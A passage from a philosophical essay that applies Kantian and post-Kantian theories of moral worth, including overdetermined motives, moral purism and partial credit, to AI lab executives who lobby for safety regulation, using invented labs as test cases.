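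If lobbying is permissible but not a duty, then on Herman's account nobody can do it from duty. Like going for a walk, it would lack moral worth even if the lab made no money from it, and this would not be a criticism of the lab. But Kant also says that we have a duty to help others where we can, and lobbying for a good law might be one way to help.

A lab director might also be sincere but wrong. Suppose she pushes for a law because she believes it is her duty, and the law shuts out startups without protecting anyone. McCarty thinks that a wrong action like this can still have moral worth. *Non-accidental rightness* likewise argues that people can act from duty and do wrong, and that if they are sincere and have judged carefully, they have done all that morality can require. Herman disagrees, because she thinks acting from duty is special because it leads to right action, and not by accident.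 Kant's text seems to support her, since he writes that for actions contrary to duty, the question whether someone did them from duty "cannot arise at all". But even on the more generous view, the director must have judged carefully, so her sincerity is worth much less if she never asked anyone outside the company who the law would hurt.

The shopkeeper also deals only with people who choose to buy from him. Santori (2024), in *The Market in the Kingdom of Ends*, argues that Kant regarded buying and selling as neither necessarily immoral nor morally neutral. Santori describes an ideal Kantian market in which people pursue their own aims while helping others pursue theirs. A fair sale can fit that description, because both sides agree to it and both gain. But a law that a lab lobbies for also binds rivals who never agreed to it, so the lab cannot defend its lobbying as a fair exchange.

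### Motives that nobody can see

Kant writes that experience cannot establish with certainty even one case in which a person acted purely from duty. Even when we examine ourselves as honestly as we can and find nothing but duty that could have moved us to make a great sacrifice, hidden self-love may have been the real cause, because we like to flatter ourselves with nobler motives. He says that anyone who looks closely at people's aims keeps finding "the dear self".

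If Kant is right, Dario Amodei could be honest about his motives and still be mistaken about them, so his assurances can't prove what they are. Private emails from inside Anthropic couldn't prove it either, though they could make one answer much more likely.

If Amodei cannot be sure why he asks for regulation, neither can accusers such as David Sacks. Kant knows his shopkeeper's motive only because he made the shopkeeper up. He first says that the fair price is not enough to show that the man acts from duty, then states a few lines later that the man acted from self-interest. If the shopkeeper were real, the price alone would justify only the first statement. Likewise, a real lab's profits can leave its motive in doubt, but they are not enough to show that it acts from self-interest.

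Kant thought people have the same duties even when no one can be certain of their motives. He writes that people would have a duty to be honest with their friends even if there had never been an honest friend. Likewise, a lab should tell the truth about its models whether or not anyone believes it does so for the right reason.

### Moral purism

Some people are sure that the motive is always selfish. The business ethicists Dubbink and van Liedekerke (2020), in *Rethinking the Purity of Moral Motives in Business*, call this attitude *moral purism*. Its central idea is the *exclusion thesis*, according to which an action has moral worth only if morality is the sole motive, so that the smallest amount of self-interest removes it. They give the moral purist five characteristics. A purist:

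- hardly ever agrees that a particular action deserves moral praise;
- treats moral worth as the only kind of moral praise;
- accepts the exclusion thesis;
- examines every apparently good deed and discounts it if self-interest could explain it;
- never, or hardly ever, finds a deed that passes.

Dubbink and van Liedekerke admit that no philosopher explicitly defends purism. They have in mind an everyday habit of thought. When a company switches to green energy, for example, the purist says it must be saving money.

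A purist can discount any good act by suggesting a selfish motive for it. Nelson Mandela might have calculated that he would either die or become president. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor whom the Nazis executed, might have been hoping for heaven. If an AI lab turns down a government contract, it might want the publicity. That might be true, but a purist who would have reached the same verdict whatever the lab did has learned nothing from its decision.

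Dubbink and van Liedekerke think purism makes people cynical. The purists they describe care about morality and hope to find it, but after enough disappointments they conclude that self-interest is behind everything. Their cynicism also harms others, because people need examples (if Mandela could do something that hard, I can manage something small) and need others to notice when they try. Some businesspeople even start to describe their good deeds as selfish so that nobody can call them hypocrites. The paper offers no evidence of its own for this account. It relies on other studies to show that cynicism is common and on other writers to link it to purism.

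A version of the worry seems plausible for the labs. If a lab is attacked equally for requesting a rule that would cost it a billion dollars and one that would cost it nothing, it has less reason to request the expensive one. But praising every safety announcement would give labs no reason to do more than make announcements.

### How Kant can accept the thesis and reject purism

Most critics of purism attack the exclusion thesis, for example by arguing that a partly self-interested action can have moral worth if duty alone would have been enough to motivate it. Dubbink and van Liedekerke keep the thesis because they think Kant accepted it and a purist will never give it up. They say this puts them in a minority among Kant's readers.

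On their reading, an action has moral worth because it shows freedom. People naturally pursue their own happiness, and someone who acts from duty overcomes that pull. A self-interested action doesn't show this freedom, though it may deserve other praise. Acting purely from duty is an idea of reason, like infinity or justice. Nobody has ever seen justice itself, but people accept cutting a cake into equal slices as an example of it. According to the paper, purists insist on seeing the pure idea in a real company, and when they can't find it, they conclude that nobody acts well.

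Dubbink and van Liedekerke propose a procedure modelled on a court. Before reaching a verdict, a judge listens to a prosecutor, who treats the accused as free and responsible, and to a defence lawyer, who blames a bad upbringing. Someone judging a good deed should likewise construct both a self-interested and a moral account of it, and weigh them against each other. The purist constructs only the self-interested account and concludes that it is correct because it is possible.

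The exclusion thesis is milder than it sounds. It rules out acting for the sake of profit, but an honest businessperson may put honesty first and still welcome the profit. So even on this strict view, a lab director could deserve credit for supporting a rule that makes the lab money.

The moral account needs evidence too, and the paper gives three criteria for it:

- *Self-discipline*: the person acts against their own known wishes, like a woman who loves evenings by the fire but walks her dog in the cold rain.
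- *Sacrifice*: the person accepts a disadvantage that their other interests don't easily explain. The dog walker fails this test if she only wants to stop the dog whining all night. Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, passes when he turns generous.
- *Moral pride*: the person is glad to have acted morally and doesn't pretend otherwise.

Dubbink and van Liedekerke then apply the criteria to two family businesses. The hotel company Marriott ran a programme that trained people on welfare for jobs. Its staff drove trainees to work, arranged their day care and negotiated with their landlords, yet trainees still often arrived late or disappeared. This is good evidence of self-discipline and sacrifice. But the chief executive, J.W. Marriott Jr., insisted that the programme made business sense and said, "If it didn't we wouldn't do it." They conclude that this lack of moral pride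 weakens the moral explanation for the programme.

The other case is J.-Robert Ouimet, who ran a Canadian food company. He made his managers meet people in a family setting before hiring them, and again before firing them, so that they would see more than an employee. He admitted to losing his temper in meetings, leaving the room, and coming back to apologize. He was openly proud of all this and refused to call it a trick for raising productivity. Dubbink and van Liedekerke consider his moral account the stronger of the two. They also report that the company had no strike in 75 years and that its profit index rose from 100 in 1990 to 260 in 2002, facts a purist would point to. They give no final verdict on either man.

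Moral pride is the weakest of the criteria because any company can easily express it. Marriott may only have been reassuring his shareholders. Daniela Amodei's remark that safety is good for business would count against a moral account of Anthropic. Her description of safety in the same talk as "a form of radical responsibility" would count in favour of one, but she could have made either remark whatever her motives were.

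The sacrifice criterion is better, but it favours converts such as Scrooge, whose generosity is impressive because he used to be a miser. Someone who had worried about AI for ten years might find it easy to campaign for safety rules, and would show little sign of a struggle. Dubbink and van Liedekerke also limit their argument to individuals and family businesses, leaving open whether a company such as Anthropic can act with moral worth.

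### Without Kant's two worlds

Their argument relies on one of Kant's most disputed ideas. He held that people belong to the natural world, where science can trace everything they do to causes, but must also regard themselves as free in a way science can never explain. This is why Dubbink and van Liedekerke say that a self-interested account is always available, and that a moral account can describe a free choice but never explain it. They add that purists must also accept this two-world view, because purists believe people can rise above their nature, even if they rarely do.

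Readers who think that people are entirely part of nature can still use the procedure. On their view too, a clever critic can invent a selfish motive for almost any good deed, so inventing one proves very little. Weighing the selfish explanation against the unselfish one may even be easier for them, because both are ordinary explanations of the same kind. Concern for other people has causes, such as upbringing or the death of a friend, and evidence can favour it over greed.

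These readers, however, give up the paper's reason for accepting the exclusion thesis. If moral worth doesn't come from overcoming nature, it is unclear why a little self-interest should destroy all of it. A purist also needs only the psychological claim that people could put others before themselves but hardly ever do, not a belief in two worlds.

The metaphysics also changes some verdicts. Dubbink and van Liedekerke imagine a businessperson who starts to care about possible child labour in her supply chain. If guilt moved her, they say, she acted from self-interest and praise is uncalled for. This makes sense if every natural feeling counts as self-interest. Without that theory, most people would say that her guilt is a sign of a conscience. The same goes for a lab director who worries about what her model could do to strangers, even if the rule she asks for also makes her richer.

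## What if concern for safety would have been enough on its own?

When critics say that a lab director wants regulation for the money, she can reply that she would have asked for it anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether she deserves any moral credit if this is true. Richard Henson's *What Kant Might Have Said* began the modern debate in 1979. It discusses overdetermined actions, where duty and some other motive would each have been enough alone. Barbara Herman replied in 1981, and most later writers have defended or revised one of their positions.

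### Why Kant went to his lectures

Henson's example was Kant himself, who had a duty to lecture at the University of Königsberg. According to Jungmann de Castro (2005), in *Is Moral Worth Compatible with Cooperating Inclinations?*, Henson imagined that Kant might also have enjoyed lecturing, cared about his students and not wanted anyone to think him irresponsible. Suppose any one of these motives would have been enough to get him to the lecture hall, and so would duty. Henson thought Kant could give three answers to the question whether he lectured from duty:

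- Yes, because duty was present and would have been enough.
- No, because other motives were helping.
- It depends which motive he acted on, and a list of the motives he had doesn't settle that.

Henson thought the *Groundwork* committed Kant to denying moral worth to an action that other motives also supported, even if duty would have been enough on its own. *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth* (Banham, 2011) traces this reading to a passage about a man who helps people because he enjoys it. Kant denies that his kindness has moral worth. Grief then leaves the man with no desire to help anybody, but he rouses himself and helps someone because it is his duty. Kant writes that his action has genuine moral worth only then. Henson compared him to a badly wounded soldier who has lost his comrades and still holds a bridge for twelve hours until reinforcements come. He called this the *battle-citation*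 model, after the text that goes with a medal. On this model, an action has moral worth only if duty prevails without help from other motives.

Henson found a less strict model in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*. He compared it to a *fitness report*, in which an officer certifies that a soldier is ready to fight, whether or not there has been a battle. On the fitness-report model, an action has moral worth if respect for duty was present and would have been enough on its own, even if other motives were present and would have been enough too. A director who would have asked for the rule out of concern for safety alone meets this condition. Henson thought the two models were inconsistent, and that Kant ended up with both because he had not thought enough about overdetermination.

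The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked the strict view by imagining a man who enjoys helping his friends and so worries that he isn't virtuous. Schiller advises him to despise his friends and help them with disgust. According to Banham's account of Henson's reply, the joke works only if acting without moral worth is a moral failing, and the *Groundwork* doesn't treat it as one. People don't have to seek out chances to act with moral worth, just as soldiers aren't expected to start a battle to win a medal.

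### Enough in which circumstances?

Herman objects to the fitness-report model because "would have been enough" can mean two things. Suppose one person owns a lab called Alder and makes all its decisions. Advocating a law on outside testing would cost her $10 million in legal fees and studies. She would spend up to $12 million purely because she thinks it is her duty, and she also expects the law to bring in $15 million. Either motive alone would lead her to spend the $10 million, so her advocacy is overdetermined, and on the fitness-report model it has moral worth.

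Now suppose the law would instead cost Alder $15 million. Asking for it would cost her $25 million in all, far more than the $12 million she would spend from duty, so she keeps quiet. Her sense of duty and her interest in money have not changed. Herman makes this objection with a shopkeeper whose sense of duty would keep him honest if honesty brought no profit, but not if cheating did. His honesty is then partly luck, so Herman denies that it has moral worth.

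Henson could reply that duty must be enough even when it conflicts with profit. But the sense of duty of Alder's owner would then have to outweigh $25 million, or $60 million if the law might cost her $50 million. Herman rejects this stricter test too because, according to *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (Banham, 2011), she thinks it confuses the moral worth of an action with the virtue of a person. Returning a lost wallet from duty today is still a good action even if the same person keeps a much fatter one next year. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant repeats a British politician's remark that every man has his price, and leaves readers to decide whether it is true. If it is, nobody has ever done anything that would pass the stricter test.

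Herman chooses the third answer about Kant's lectures. An action has moral worth if duty is its *primary motive*, the one the person actually acted on. Other motives may be present as long as the person doesn't act on them. She also gives duty a separate role, as a limit on what people may do from other motives. She answers Henson well on the grieving man, too. Kant describes the man acting first only from sympathy and then only from duty, but never feeling sympathy while acting from duty, so the passage doesn't show that feeling it would have taken away the action's moral worth.

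It is less clear that Herman's own view removes the luck. Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, objects that Herman and Henson both treat duty as a force that can be stronger or weaker. On that picture, a person might act on duty only because the pull of profit happened to be weak that day. Simmons looks instead at the rule a person has adopted, using the example of a shopkeeper for whom duty and profit are each enough to motivate honesty. Her rule might be "I shall always be honest in my dealings with others," or it might be to act honestly "except when the profit motive says not to." While she has competitors, she charges the same prices under either rule, but only the first gives her honesty moral worth. If she held the first rule but later corners the market and starts to cheat, she has abandoned that rule, and her earlier honesty keeps its worth.

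This is an improvement, because a person can hold a rule firmly today and drop it next year. But Simmons also thinks that a shopkeeper who has really adopted the first rule would have been honest on that occasion whatever the circumstances. This brings back the stricter test, though it applies to only one occasion at a time.

The rule for a lab also has to be different from the shopkeeper's, because honesty allows no exceptions. Simmons explains that, for Kant, the duty to help others requires people to give up part of their own well-being but lets them consider their true needs in deciding how much. If asking for a safety law falls under this duty, Alder's owner could follow the rule "I will ask for good safety laws unless the cost would ruin me" and still be acting morally. She would not be acting morally if her rule were "I will ask for them when they pay." If $15 million would ruin her,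 her silence about a law that costs her that much fits both rules.

### Can a motive be present and do nothing?

Herman's view requires that a person can have a motive that favours what she does without acting on that motive. The philosopher Lewis White Beck had already found this close to contradictory in 1955. He asked how someone could have "two motives pointing in the same direction" if only one of them had any effect. Noa Latham later made a similar objection to Herman.

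*Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive* (Isserow 2022) suggests that the two sides may disagree about what a motive is. Beck's objection makes sense if desires are causes, since a cause that has no effect isn't a cause. Kantians think a desire is at first only an *incentive*, something that counts in favour of an action. It becomes a motive when the person adopts it as a reason for acting. Kant writes that an incentive can move a person only so far as he "has incorporated it into his maxim", the principle he acts on.

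People do sometimes seem to act on one motive while having another that favours the same act. A teacher marking the exam of a pupil she is fond of can give full marks because the answers are correct, not because of her fondness. But courts don't rely on judges being able to do this. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies in a case usually has to withdraw, even if she is sure that she would ignore them.

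Jungmann de Castro, who defends a view close to Herman's, finds support in Kant's examples of people who resist a desire that opposes their duty. If we can decline to act on such a desire, perhaps we can also decline to act on one that favours duty. Success is easier to recognise in the first case, because someone who resists the temptation to keep a wallet gives it back. Alder's owner would ask for the same law whether she acted from duty alone or for the $15 million, so she may have no way of telling whether she has set the money aside as a motive.

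Nicol (2000), in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*, credits Herman with solving one problem. People can't choose their feelings, so if having a helpful feeling removed moral worth, only those who happen to dislike their duties could earn it. Herman avoids this because, on her view, a feeling doesn't remove moral worth while it remains an incentive. But Nicol points out that people can also act on both motives, and Herman holds that a nonmoral motive in the maxim "is disqualifying". Someone who helps a neighbour from both duty and affection therefore gets no moral credit, while someone who helps her grudgingly, from duty alone, gets it. Nicol finds this as hard to accept as the view Herman set out to replace.

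Isserow also thinks the Kantian answer doesn't address the objection, even if it is coherent. Critics who defend love and sympathy against Kant want these feelings to be able to motivate an action without making it less morally worthy. Herman lets us have the feelings, but, as Benjamin Ferguson put it in 2012, they are "screened off" from the choice.

As Isserow describes it, Ferguson's compromise keeps Kant's claim that a morally worthy action must come from duty but drops the claim that it must come *solely* from duty. A person could then act from both duty and sympathy and still deserve credit. This minimum requirement leaves open how strong the motive of duty has to be.

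### A will that needs help

Alder's owner has more motive than she needs. Many people have less, a condition Kant calls *impurity* in the *Religion*. It is the second of three degrees of evil he distinguishes in human nature. The first, *frailty*, is adopting a good principle but being too weak to follow it. Impurity is meaning to do one's duty but needing incentives besides the moral law to do it. The third, *wickedness*, is putting other incentives ahead of the moral law. Kant regards the guilt of frailty and impurity as unintentional and the guilt of wickedness as deliberate. He suspects that impurity is very common, writing that the human heart usually needs incentives besides the moral law, and "perhaps, every time".

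The same book comes close to discussing overdetermination, which Henson thought Kant had neglected. Kant writes that everyone adopts both the moral law and self-love into their maxims, and that either would be enough to move a person if it were alone. Since good and bad people have both, the difference between them must lie in which one they make the condition of the other. A lab owner who makes money only as long as it is safe could have the same motives as one who is careful only as long as it pays, and the two could behave identically for years.

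This passage supports Simmons, who relies on it, more than it supports Henson, because it is about how a person ranks her motives, while Henson's test is about whether one of them was strong enough. Strict readers can also quote it, since Kant goes on to say that people ought to have adopted the moral law as "the sole incentive".

### Four labs

Three more invented labs, Birch, Cedar and Elm, show where these views differ. Each has a single owner, so the lab's motive is her motive. As at Alder, asking for the law costs $10 million. Each owner would spend some amount from duty alone, expects some commercial gain, and asks for the law if the two together exceed $10 million. All four labs, including Alder, ask for it.

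The table assumes that they are right to think asking is a duty. It also assumes that their concern for safety is a motive of duty, because fear of dying and pity for strangers don't count toward moral worth under Henson's test or Herman's. The *sole-motive view* in the table is the strictest form of the exclusion thesis, in which any helping motive removes moral worth, even one the person didn't act on.

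| Lab | Safety alone enough? | Commerce alone enough? | Sole-motive view | Henson's fitness report | Herman | Ferguson's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes ($12 million) | Yes ($15 million) | No worth | Worth | Worth only if she acted on safety alone | Met if safety was one of her reasons |
| Birch | Yes ($12 million) | No ($4 million) | No worth | Worth | Worth only if she acted on safety alone | Met |
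| Cedar | No ($4 million) | Yes ($15 million) | No worth | No worth | No worth | Met if safety was one of her reasons |
| Elm | No ($6 million) | No ($6 million) | No worth | No worth | No worth | Met |

On the sole-motive view, none of the four owners earns credit, because each had a commercial motive that favoured the law. The same is true on Henson's battle citation. The sole-motive view is hardest to accept for Birch, whose owner spends $10 million to gain $4 million. Her sense of duty leaves her $6 million poorer, yet she gets no credit because of the $4 million gain. If the law had brought in nothing, she would still have asked for it, and she would have earned credit on the sole-motive view.

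Henson and Herman disagree about Alder and Birch because Henson judges from the figures alone, while Herman needs to know what the owner was thinking. Suppose Birch's owner thought, "It is my duty, and we'll get some of the money back," and counted both as reasons. Herman would then deny that her act had moral worth, even though her sense of duty would have been enough on its own. If she noticed the $4 million but gave it no weight, Herman would say the act had moral worth. Someone who agrees with Beck will doubt that these are two different states of mind.

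Herman and Henson agree that the commercial gain must have been part of what the two owners in Cedar and Elm acted on, because they would have kept quiet without it. Ferguson's minimum is more favorable to them.

Elm's owner is a clear example of what Kant calls impurity. Her sense of duty is real, but neither it nor her interest in money would have been enough on its own. Asking left her $4 million poorer, a loss she would not have accepted for commercial reasons, so she would not have asked if she had not cared about safety. Alder's owner also cared about safety, but this made no difference to what she did, since she would have asked for the $15 million anyway. Yet Henson gives moral worth to Alder's owner and denies it to Elm's.

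Henson could answer that moral worth depends on how committed a person is, not on what her commitment changes, and Alder's owner is twice as committed. But his test doesn't measure commitment very well either. If the lawyers had charged $5 million instead of $10 million, the $6 million that Elm's owner would spend from duty would have covered the fee, and her action would have had moral worth, even though her motives would have been the same. Herman's complaint about luck applies here too, this time as a reason to think Henson's test is too strict.

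Ferguson's minimum looks too easy to meet in Cedar's case. The owner makes $5 million from the law after her costs and would have asked for it even if she didn't care about safety. She still meets the minimum if she counted safety among her reasons. So does an owner who would have spent only $1 from duty, as long as she really counted it. Ferguson's change lets Elm qualify, but excluding the $1 owner requires a rule about how strong the motive of duty must be, and any such rule will bring back some of the luck that troubles Henson's test.

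None of the columns uses the ranking of motives in the *Religion*. That ranking would divide the owners differently, since Alder's owner might put either safety or profit first. If she puts profit first, Simmons would deny her moral worth, even though her sense of duty was enough on its own for her to support this law.

### Profit in place of sympathy

Most of this literature is about duty together with sympathy because defenders of Kant wanted to show that he could admire a warm-hearted person. *About the Groundwork* explains that overdetermination was a popular answer in the 1980s and 1990s to complaints about Kant's view of moral worth, including the complaint that acts of kindness and gratitude deserve moral praise even when people don't do them from duty. Kant's defenders faced no similar pressure to show that he could admire a greedy person, and in Herman's argument the profit motive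 is mainly a source of trouble.

Henson's test applies unchanged to profit, because it requires only that duty would have been strong enough on its own. But passing the test is weaker evidence that someone will do right next time when the second motive is profit rather than sympathy. Sympathy rarely conflicts with the duty to help others, though it can, as when a friend wants help with a burglary. Profit conflicts with safety whenever a safety test delays a release.

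On Herman's view, sympathy and profit can each be present as an incentive without depriving an action of moral worth, but an action motivated by either lacks it. Kant also groups them, listing "even a kindly instinct such as sympathy" beside ambition and self-love. So a critic who accepts Kant's reasons for excluding profit must also exclude kindness, and a defender of the labs can claim for profit whatever Herman allows for sympathy.

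A lab, though, may find it harder to claim that the benefit to itself was not one of its reasons. A kind person can help a neighbour without thinking about how pleasant it will feel, but a lab owner deciding whether to spend $10 million supporting a safety law has to consider how the law would affect her revenue, since she has salaries to pay. She can look at the forecast without making it a reason to ask for the law, but this takes more discipline than most people need to be kind.

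Ferguson's compromise carries over least well from sympathy to profit. The main reason for allowing sympathy as a second motive is that sympathy seems good in itself. Suppose Elm's owner expected no profit, but her second motive was a wish to reassure a sister who is terrified of AI, and this was worth $6 million to her. Most people would think well of her for both motives. If her second motive was profit, they might still admire her concern for the public, but not her interest in the money, even if they saw nothing wrong with it. Someone could therefore accept Ferguson's minimum for duty and sympathy but reject it for duty and profit. Kant could not, because he doesn't think that sympathy has this special merit.

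Beck's objection matters more for the labs than for kind people. If he is right that nobody can have a motive that favours an action without also acting on it, then any owner who wants the profit acts partly for profit, and on Herman's view her action has no moral worth. Herman's view then gives the same result as the sole-motive view, and the labs get credit only for requests that bring them no commercial gain they care about. A reader who finds that too harsh has to either agree with Kant's defenders that Alder's owner might disregard $15 million while deciding, or give up the idea that acting partly for profit always removes moral worth.

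## Can advocacy earn partial moral credit?

Some philosophers reject both Kant's link between moral worth and duty and the idea that moral worth is all or nothing. On their view, someone who asks for a safety law because it will prevent deaths can deserve credit without thinking about duty, and that credit comes in degrees.

*Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes two main positions on which motive gives an action moral worth. Some philosophers say that an action has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. Others say she must do it because of the features that make it right. Suppose a law on outside testing is right because it will prevent someone from making a virus that would kill thousands of people. A director might support the law because she thinks doing so is right, or because she wants to save those people.

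### The reasons that make a law right

Julia Markovits defends the view about right-making features in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). She defines an action as having moral worth if and only if the person's "motivating reasons for acting coincide with the reasons morally justifying the action" (quoted in Fearnley, *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, 2022).

Arpaly had already reached a similar view in *Moral Worth* (2002), but her objection to Kant's shopkeeper differs from Kant's. Kant worried that self-interest is unreliable. Arpaly imagines a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. She thinks the shopkeeper's honesty would still be a kind of accident, just as it is an accident that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a great novel. So if customers immediately abandoned any lab that released an unsafe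 model, a purely greedy lab might be as careful as any other, but its owner would still deserve no credit for it.

Most real cases are more mixed. Rowan, another invented lab, has a single owner, and asking for the testing law costs her $10 million. She would spend up to $18 million to prevent the deaths, but she also expects to make $6 million by taking customers from a rival that isn't ready for the tests. The law is right because it prevents deaths, so only the first of her two reasons matches its justification.

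Markovits's definition, read literally, might exclude her. But Markovits adds in a footnote that some nonmoral motivation "may be okay" if the person is also "fully motivated" by the reasons that justify the action. Fearnley points out that the meaning of "fully" is unclear. If it means that those reasons would have been enough on their own, Markovits's condition is close to Henson's test, with concern for people in place of duty, and Rowan's owner passes.

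The definition also gives only a yes or a no. To explain why some actions deserve more praise than others, Markovits proposed in 2012 that an action is heroic if most of the people judging it would have lacked the moral strength to do it. A firefighter's neighbours might call a rescue heroic while the other firefighters call it part of the job, and both could be correct. Likewise, an investor who would never have spent the $10 million might admire Rowan's owner, while a campaigner who gave up a career for the cause might not. This describes quite well how people argue about the labs, but it is a strange way to measure what someone deserves. Fearnley objects that Wonder Woman's rescue of some children is no less praiseworthy just because Superman would have done the same.

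### What "partly" could mean

Hazel's owner, like Rowan's, asks for the law at a cost of $10 million. She would spend up to $9 million to prevent the deaths, and expects the law to bring in $3 million in new business. Both owners act partly to save lives and partly for market share, but whether they are equally good depends on what "partly" means.

Partial credit might depend on how much influence each motive had. Preventing deaths supplies three quarters of the motivation in both labs, measured by what each owner would spend or expects to gain. Credit might instead depend on the number of reasons, which would make it one out of two in both labs. Counting reasons is fairly arbitrary, though, because an owner who lists "more customers" and "happier investors" separately lowers her score to one in three even though her motives are the same. Or credit might depend on whether the advocacy would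 continue if the commercial gain disappeared. Rowan's owner would still ask for the law, but Hazel's would not.

None of these philosophers measures credit by counting reasons. Markovits comes closest, because her definition compares the person's reasons for acting with the reasons that justify the action. But her footnote is about how fully the right reasons moved the person. She explicitly rejects persistence as a requirement. "We all have our breaking points", she writes, and if moral worth required a concern that could survive almost anything, hardly any action would have it.

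For Arpaly, the credit depends on how deeply the person cares about what is morally important. She compares three people who give to charity. One would give even through a severe depression, another gives only while her life is going well, and the third gives because the charity happened to phone while her credit card was near the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but they don't deserve equal praise. The signs of how much someone cares are what it would take to stop her, what upsets her, and what she notices. A lab owner who cares deeply about strangers should feel sick when a test shows that her model can design a virus, and should ask about such tests before a journalist does.

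By this measure, Rowan's owner probably deserves more credit than Hazel's. But if Hazel is nearly bankrupt, being willing to spend $9 million there may show deeper concern than being willing to spend $18 million at a rich lab. This is a good reason to treat persistence as evidence of concern, as Arpaly does, rather than as what earns the credit.

Hazel's owner still earns partial credit on Arpaly's account. Arpaly describes a student who has always wanted to take calculus but doubts that she is good enough. She takes it only when it turns out to satisfy a degree requirement, and she is grateful for the push. Her professor would be unfair to treat her like a classmate who has no interest in the subject. Hazel's owner likewise had a real concern but needed the $3 million before she would act on it. Under Henson's test, that concern would earn her no credit.

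Arpaly later developed the account with Timothy Schroeder. As Fearnley describes their version, credit depends on how strong a desire for the good the action displays. A saint and an ordinary person who give a lost driver directions deserve equal praise, since giving directions doesn't take much goodness. Of these views, this one comes closest to measuring causal influence, though it measures the amount of good motivation and not its share. It would bring the two owners closer in credit, because asking for the law costs only $10 million, so Rowan's owner never has to show that she would have spent another $8 million.

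Fearnley thinks Arpaly and Schroeder's view gives people extra credit for being tempted. In her example, Lola and Kirke each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF. Lola gives hers at once. Kirke paces for hours because he badly wants to keep the money, so he needs a stronger desire to help before he gives it away. On their view he earns more praise, which seems unfair to Lola. It would be equally odd to admire one lab owner more than another because she agonised over a profit the other never thought about.

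Fearnley makes moral worth depend on persistence. An action has moral worth only if the person would also have acted well, for the right reasons, in a range of similar situations. The more such situations there are, the more praise she deserves. Fearnley's example is a politician who volunteers at a food bank both to help poor people and to help her career. If she would have stayed away after hearing that the newspapers planned to call her a hypocrite, that counts against her.

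A woman who runs a marathon for charity loses no credit just because she would have stopped if she had broken her ankle. Fearnley therefore considers only comparatively normal situations. For a lab, these would presumably include a hostile article, a disappointing quarter or the loss of a customer, but not the collapse of the industry. Hazel's owner might then get no credit, because losing an expected $3 million is an ordinary event in business.

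### An executive who never thinks about duty

Suppose that Rowan's owner lies awake picturing hospitals full of infected people, but has never asked herself whether supporting the law is right. She is concerned for other people, not just her own safety. Markovits and Arpaly would not hold it against her that she never thinks about duty, because the people in the hospitals are the reason the law is right.

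Paulina Sliwa disagrees. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), she requires the person to know that the action is right and to do it for that reason. She requires knowledge because wanting to do right isn't enough. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks killing people is generally fine but killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish. He wants to do the right thing, and does it, but he deserves no praise. Sliwa can agree, since a true belief held for such a bad reason isn't knowledge. But her account also denies credit to Rowan's owner, who has much better reasons than Ron but hasn't put them in moral terms.

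Zoë Johnson King reaches a similar result in *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing* (2020). She argues that people do something by accident if they have no idea they are doing it. On this view, an action has moral worth only if the person deliberately does the right thing, so Rowan's owner, who saves lives deliberately, would still do the right thing by accident. Isserow replies with the example of a talented young philosopher who is convinced her papers are mediocre. She isn't trying to write excellent papers, because she thinks that is beyond her, but when she writes one, it is no accident because it comes from her skill. Isserow thinks an action can likewise come from moral competence if the person responds to what makes it right, whether or not she thinks of it as right.

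Johnson King's more recent book, *Praiseworthiness*, gives people like Rowan's owner more ways to earn credit. In an interview for APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), she calls her view "The Partial Credit Approach", because people don't have to be perfect to be praiseworthy. They can earn credit for what they care about and for what they try to do about it. They earn extra credit when they deliberately bring about something good by acting on those cares, and moral worth is a special case of this extra credit. So even if her advocacy had no moral worth, Rowan's owner could still deserve praise for caring about the people in the hospitals and trying to protect them, whether or not the law passed.

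A harder case is an executive who thinks she is doing wrong. Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft. On her reading, Huck acts because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, so he deserves praise despite his terrible moral beliefs. A lab executive could be in a similar position if she had learned at business school that her only duty was to the shareholders. She asks for a law that will cost them money because she can't stop thinking about the people who might die, and she is ashamed of her weakness. Sliwa would have to deny that her action has moral worth.

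In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues that the two motives can't both be sufficient for moral worth. If wanting to do right gives actions moral worth, she says, it should also excuse people who honestly try to do right and fail, so an honest belief that an action is right would remove blame. But ignorance can remove credit as well as blame. Eve isn't to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly thinks is vitamins, and she deserves no credit if she gives him vitamins that she thinks are poison. So an honest belief that an action is wrong should remove credit, and Huck and the ashamed executive would get none. Anyone who wants to praise them has to deny that wanting to do right confers moral worth.

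The comparison with Eve is the weakest part of this argument. If Eve thinks the pill is poison, she can't be giving it to Sasha for the sake of his health, so she lacks the good motive. The executive has the good motive and is wrong only about whether that motive is good. Someone who accepts both motives could say that this is why the executive keeps her credit and Eve doesn't.

### Profit within moral limits

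A lab owner might say that she is in business to make money, but only in ways that are safe. She acts for profit within limits set by her sense of duty. Isserow examines several theories that give duty this limiting role. In these theories, duty is a *secondary motive*, meaning a background concern that controls when a person acts on her other motives.

Barbara Herman and Marcia Baron both describe duty in this role, but neither uses it to decide whether a single action has moral worth. For that, Herman requires duty to be the primary motive, the one the person acts on, while Baron is more interested in how people conduct themselves over a lifetime. Philip Stratton-Lake does use it that way in *Kant, Duty and Moral Worth* (2000). He holds that an action has moral worth if the person acts on the reasons that make it right, and would act on them only if she judged the action to be right.

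This gives the careful profit-seeker no moral worth, although it seems to suit her. Suppose the owner of Sorrel, another invented lab, asks for the testing law because it will make her $15 million, but would never support a law she thought was harmful. She limits her pursuit of profit, but profit isn't what makes the law right. Isserow notes that, for Stratton-Lake, if Beth helped her friend John move house to impress him, her action would have no moral worth. According to Fearnley, Stratton-Lake also denies moral worth to every overdetermined action. That excludes even Alder's owner, whose concern for safety would have been enough by itself.

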